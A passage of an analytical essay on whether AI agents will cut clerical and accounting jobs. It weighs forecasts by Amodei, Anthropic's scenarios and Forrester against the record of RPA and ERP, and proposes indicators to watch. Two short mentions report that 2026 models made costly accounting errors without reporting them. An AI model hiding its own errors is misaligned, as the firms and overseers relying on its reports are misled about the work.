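| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | February 2026 | AI will fully automate most tasks done at a computer, including accounting | Early to mid-2027 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Quoted in June 2026 | Talk of AI reducing jobs is "complete nonsense" | None |
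| Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics | July 2026 | AI will not noticeably raise US unemployment | July 2027 |
| 400 US chief executives | October 2026 | Nearly nine in ten expect to hire more workers | None |

Suleyman predicted that tasks would be automated, which need not mean fewer jobs. By June he had also walked back his comments, according to *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026).

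McCrory and Amodei work for the same company and could both be right, since McCrory's forecast covers only one year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so the earliest part of the period Amodei gave has passed without the rise he predicted. McCrory also found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate than among other workers. This comparison is a weak test of whether employers are hiring less, because official statistics usually classify unemployed people by their last job. Someone who never got a first job as a clerk, for example, isn't counted as an unemployed clerk.

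Anthropic's economists have also modelled the US economy in 2030 under three scenarios, without saying which is most likely. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the main figures. In the "modest" scenario, AI does 4% of the economy's tasks and has little effect on jobs. In the "substantial" scenario, AI does 12% of tasks, white-collar employment falls by about 4%, and unemployment is 4.6%. In the "extreme" scenario, AI does nearly a third of tasks, white-collar employment falls by more than 20%, and unemployment is nearly 12%.

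Only the extreme scenario reaches the unemployment that Amodei described. A 20% fall in white-collar jobs would also match his "half" if entry-level jobs made up 40% of the total and took the whole loss. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the extreme scenario would probably require both self-improving AI and fast adoption. Some of the outside economists who reviewed the model considered this scenario more of a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data, and some questioned whether the exposed occupations will shrink at all.

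Much of the disagreement is about how quickly firms will use what AI can do. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, reports that actual use is a fraction of what the tools can do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the technology to improve very fast but spread more slowly than most people assume. Nolan also quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, who thinks that, apart from coding agents, AI companies have yet to build a product that makes most white-collar workers meaningfully more productive.

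The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit economic growth. Moll lists five conditions for such growth, including that automation spreads far faster than it ever has. Their argument is weaker against predictions of fewer clerks, because a firm could halve its accounts department in an economy that grows at 2% a year.

### How Forrester's forecasts turned out

RPA and earlier kinds of AI also prompted forecasts of large job losses. Forrester, a research firm, made three that are old enough to check. Gaudin reported the first in 2016, in *A.I. and robotics could replace 6% of U.S. jobs by 2021*, and VentureBeat reported the second in 2018. Forrester published the third as an update to its research on the future of jobs.

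| Period | US jobs lost to automation | US jobs created by it | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2021 | Up to 6% | – | – |
| 2019 alone | About 10% | 3% | About 7% |
| 2017 to 2027 | 24.7 million (17%) | 14.9 million (10%) | 9.8 million (about 7%) |

The gross loss is the number of jobs that automation removes, and the net loss subtracts the jobs it creates. In the third forecast, the gross loss was two and a half times the net loss, so people who quote only the gross figure make the forecast sound worse than it was.

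A net loss of 7% in 2019 would have been about 10 million jobs. Official payroll figures show that US employers added about 2 million jobs that year, and unemployment never rose above 4%. If automation had removed 10 million jobs, the rest of the economy would have had to create 12 million that year. Forrester also predicted that the losses would not drive up unemployment, which is hard to reconcile with its figures.

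The gross forecast is harder to check because there are no official statistics on jobs lost to automation, but the expected size of the RPA market allows a partial check. Forrester expected that market to reach $1.7 billion in 2019. At the $13,000 a year that Willcocks and colleagues give for one robot, that would pay for about 130,000 robots. If each did the work of two people, as at the energy company (probably npower), they would replace 260,000 people. That is less than 0.2% of US jobs, even if every robot was in the United States. Forrester's 10% also included other AI and physical robots, but to reach that figure, these would have had to replace more than 50 times as many people as RPA.

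Forrester may have meant work equal to 10% of jobs, much as automation programmes report capacity hours. Even so, its forecasts don't fit together well. If 10% of jobs disappeared in 2019 alone, its forecast of 6% by 2021 was much too low, and more than half of the losses it expected over ten years would have happened in one year.

The pandemic makes the 2021 forecast almost impossible to test with employment totals, because employers cut over 20 million jobs in April 2020 for reasons unrelated to robots. The forecast for 2027 still has a year to run. Its percentages imply that the US started with about 145 million jobs, and by May 2025 the country had 155.5 million. This doesn't refute the forecast, since economic growth could have hidden a loss of several million jobs. However, the number of full-time data entry keyers, who did the kind of typing that RPA could most easily take over, fell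 more slowly after 2015 than before.

Forrester, one of the more cautious forecasters, dismissed a figure of 69 million lost jobs that it attributed to "many pundits". The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, has underestimated some job losses, such as those among telemarketers and ticket agents. This record is a good reason to distrust exact totals with near deadlines, including Amodei's, but it gives little reason to expect that AI agents will have only a small effect.

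### The argument that agents will repeat the past

Brown, in *The Agent Hype Will Hit the Same Wall as RPA*, argues that companies will discover agents' limits within 12 to 18 months, and that within 24 months the market will see them as tools rather than replacements for people. With the evidence on the other technologies added, the argument has four steps:

1. Earlier tools also promised to remove office work, and removed less than promised.
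2. Exceptions, integration and the need to redesign processes held them back.
3. Agents face the same limits.
4. So job losses from agents will be gradual.

The first step is true of the forecasts above, but less true over a longer period. The number of data entry keyers fell by two-thirds in about 23 years, and Ford cut its accounts payable staff by 75% where it changed the process. The slowdown in Brown's own figures is also milder than a wall. He says growth in the RPA market slowed from 63% to 22% by 2022, but a market growing at 22% a year still doubles in about three and a half years. Like the 70% figure for reengineering, his claim that 30–50% of first RPA projects failed is weak because "failed" could mean many things.

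The second step is plausible, but other things also kept clerks employed. Cabot Bank's cheque volume nearly tripled, O2's business grew, and Japanese banks were short of workers. None of the case studies can show how much of the effect came from technical limits and how much from growth. Even if the technical limits disappear, growth could still protect clerks from agents, at least in firms that are growing.

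The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is also the least secure. Brown estimates that RPA could handle 20–30% of work before the work became too complex, and he cites the 50% of customer service interactions handled by Salesforce's agents as evidence of a limit. But if the two figures are comparable, agents already handle a much larger share of work than RPA could. They may not be comparable, since Salesforce's figure covers only customer service and comes from a company that sells the agents.

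An RPA robot's limits also stayed the same until somebody rewrote its script. Agents' test scores have risen quickly as AI companies released new models, so a limit that Brown observed in one year may not hold in the next. Good evidence still supports a weaker version of the third step. In 2026, the best models made costly accounting errors without reporting them, and firms still have to set access rights and write down what their clerks know.

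Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth doesn't follow, because a firm can stop hiring before its AI agents work well. About 1.7 million people, nearly 10% of the total, are expected to leave office support occupations each year. If employers replaced none of them, the number of jobs would halve in about seven years without layoffs.

Entry-level jobs could disappear faster. If workers typically are promoted or leave after three years, about a third of these jobs become vacant each year, and a complete hiring freeze would halve their number in less than two years. A complete freeze is unlikely, but Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs could come true without firms dismissing anyone.

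A slow start to job losses can also be misleading. Lichtenberg points out that cash machines didn't eliminate bank tellers at first, but teller employment fell sharply over two decades as customers used branches less.

### The argument that agents are different

People who expect agents to have larger effects than RPA point out that agents can investigate exceptions, need less custom integration and improve whenever a vendor releases a better model. Agents can also do office work that isn't clerical.

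The breadth of what agents can do may matter most for what happens to clerks after their tasks are automated. When earlier tools took over typing, O2, Xchanging and the Japanese banks moved clerks, or planned to move them, to other work such as dealing with customers. If agents are also good at customer service and analysis, there will be fewer such jobs to move to. Amodei argues more broadly in his essay that AI may be a more general substitute for human thinking than previous technologies were.

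In Anthropic's substantial scenario, an estimated 2.5% of all workers have lost their place in knowledge work by 2030. About seven in ten of them have found jobs in other occupations, and three in ten still need to move. The new jobs may be as different as nursing or electrical work. The model doesn't track individual workers, so it can't be used to estimate how many former clerks would manage that change.

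There are three main replies to the argument that agents are different.

A person has to be accountable for each payment, because an agent can't be. The firm described earlier, with 100,000 invoices a month, needed about 67 clerks before it bought any software. If an agent did all the processing and a person spent one minute approving each invoice, the firm would need about 11 people. If a thorough check took five minutes, it would need about 56. So accountability protects many jobs only if firms check the work thoroughly, and firms under pressure to cut costs may not do so.

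McCrory also points out that Claude does not handle all the tasks in any job on the Labor Department's list, and that people with more expertise get better results from it. This is a good argument that few occupations will disappear, but a firm can cut most of a department without automating all of its tasks.

**Bottlenecks.** In May, Amodei himself brought up Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science about how much a system gains when only part of it gets faster:

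S = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Here *f* is the share of the work that speeds up, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole job becomes. If AI does 90% of a job instantly, the whole job becomes only ten times faster, because people still have to do the other 10%.

The law fits the evidence from programming reasonably well. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding activity rose 180% but software releases rose only 30%. If the steps that did not speed up fully explain this gap, writing code was originally about 36% of the work behind a release.

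Suppose 100 accounts clerks spend 40% of their time entering and matching invoices and 60% resolving exceptions. Software that does all the entering and matching leaves work for 60 clerks. If an agent can also resolve the exceptions that take up two-thirds of the remaining time, there is work for only 20. Exceptions kept clerks employed because earlier tools couldn't resolve them, and they will protect clerks' jobs from agents only as long as agents can't resolve them either.

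Amodei and Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, invoke the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. By this argument, cheaper legal advice would attract so many new clients that the number of lawyers would rise.

The argument that cheaper office work increases demand for it is stronger for an accounting practice that can take on new clients than for a purchasing department, since a firm won't order more chairs just because the paperwork costs less. The argument also depends on customers having time to respond and workers having time to retrain, but Amodei conceded that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, expects the economy to recreate jobs, but admitted that this doesn't always help a town that loses its factory.

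The replies make it unlikely that firms will need no clerks. They are weaker reasons to expect an ordinary accounts department to keep most of its staff, unless agents stop getting better at handling exceptions.

### What each earlier technology can still predict

Electronic data interchange (EDI) and other middleware show that moving data cheaply isn't enough if two systems interpret it differently, and that will still be true when agents move the data. In the 1990s, firms also kept clerks for as long as some documents arrived on paper. EDI was often not worth setting up for a small supplier, which is one of the main reasons clerks were still typing invoices more than 60 years after the first EDI system. An agent can read that supplier's PDF without the supplier having to change anything, so this limit seems the least likely to apply to agents.

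ERP systems are a better guide to how slowly organisations change. At Ford and Mobil, the large cuts came from redesigning the process, and managers can adopt an agent without doing that. The cost and length of an ERP installation are poor guides to what adopting an agent involves, because a firm can try one on a single mailbox. An easy trial may speed up adoption, but it also lets a firm add an agent to its old process.

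RPA is the closest precedent. Its users started with the easy cases, counted hours saved that nobody had measured, and often saved labour at outside providers first. The same already seems to be happening with AI agents. But unlike RPA, agents don't need someone to write every rule in advance and repair the script whenever a button moves.

Firms may also need to do more checking per completed case with agents than with RPA, even if agents return far fewer cases, and that would favour clerks. RPA software often stopped at an unfamiliar case and returned it to staff, while an agent may complete it incorrectly.

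### What to look for by the end of 2028

Under both arguments, employers would at first advertise fewer jobs and lay off few people, so the falls in hiring so far don't show which argument is right. Total unemployment isn't much better evidence, because the 4.6% in Anthropic's substantial scenario is only 0.4 percentage points above the June 2026 rate, and an ordinary slowdown could cause a rise of that size.

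More specific measures would help distinguish the two. The thresholds for bookkeeping clerks are rough. The number of these clerks has been falling by about 1.5% a year, while the number of full-time data entry keyers fell by 5.4% a year between 2000 and 2015.

| Measure | If earlier tools are a good guide | If agents are different |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disputed invoices that agents resolve correctly without a clerk | Rises at first, then levels off | Keeps rising as new models come out |
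| Hours of labour per invoice, including checking and contractors | Fall once, then stay about the same | Fall year after year |
| Number of US bookkeeping clerks | Falls by 1–2% a year | Falls by 5% a year or more |
| Experienced clerks | Mostly keep their jobs, with fewer new colleagues | Also lose jobs, or leave without being replaced |
| Clerks whose work disappears | Mostly move to other office work | Increasingly leave office work |
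| Outsourcing providers | Lose some tasks but win new clients | Lose whole contracts and shrink |

The first two rows matter most, because a firm's headcount depends on many other factors. The data for them are also the hardest to obtain, since companies rarely publish such records. A firm would have to audit a sample of the invoices its agent marked as resolved, or it would count the agent's unreported errors as successes.

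Official counts of clerks will arrive late. The employer survey's figures for May 2028 will include answers from late 2025 and probably won't appear until 2029. The household survey is published sooner but is less precise, especially for small occupations.

Anton Korinek, one of the economists behind Anthropic's scenarios, expects the next year or two to show how fast AI improves and spreads, and how much it raises productivity. The team warns that other economic shocks could obscure the early signs. A recession in 2027, for example, could cut the number of bookkeeping clerks by 5% even if agents had no effect. It would have less effect on the share of disputed invoices that an agent can resolve, so a firm that recorded this share could still learn something about what agents can do.
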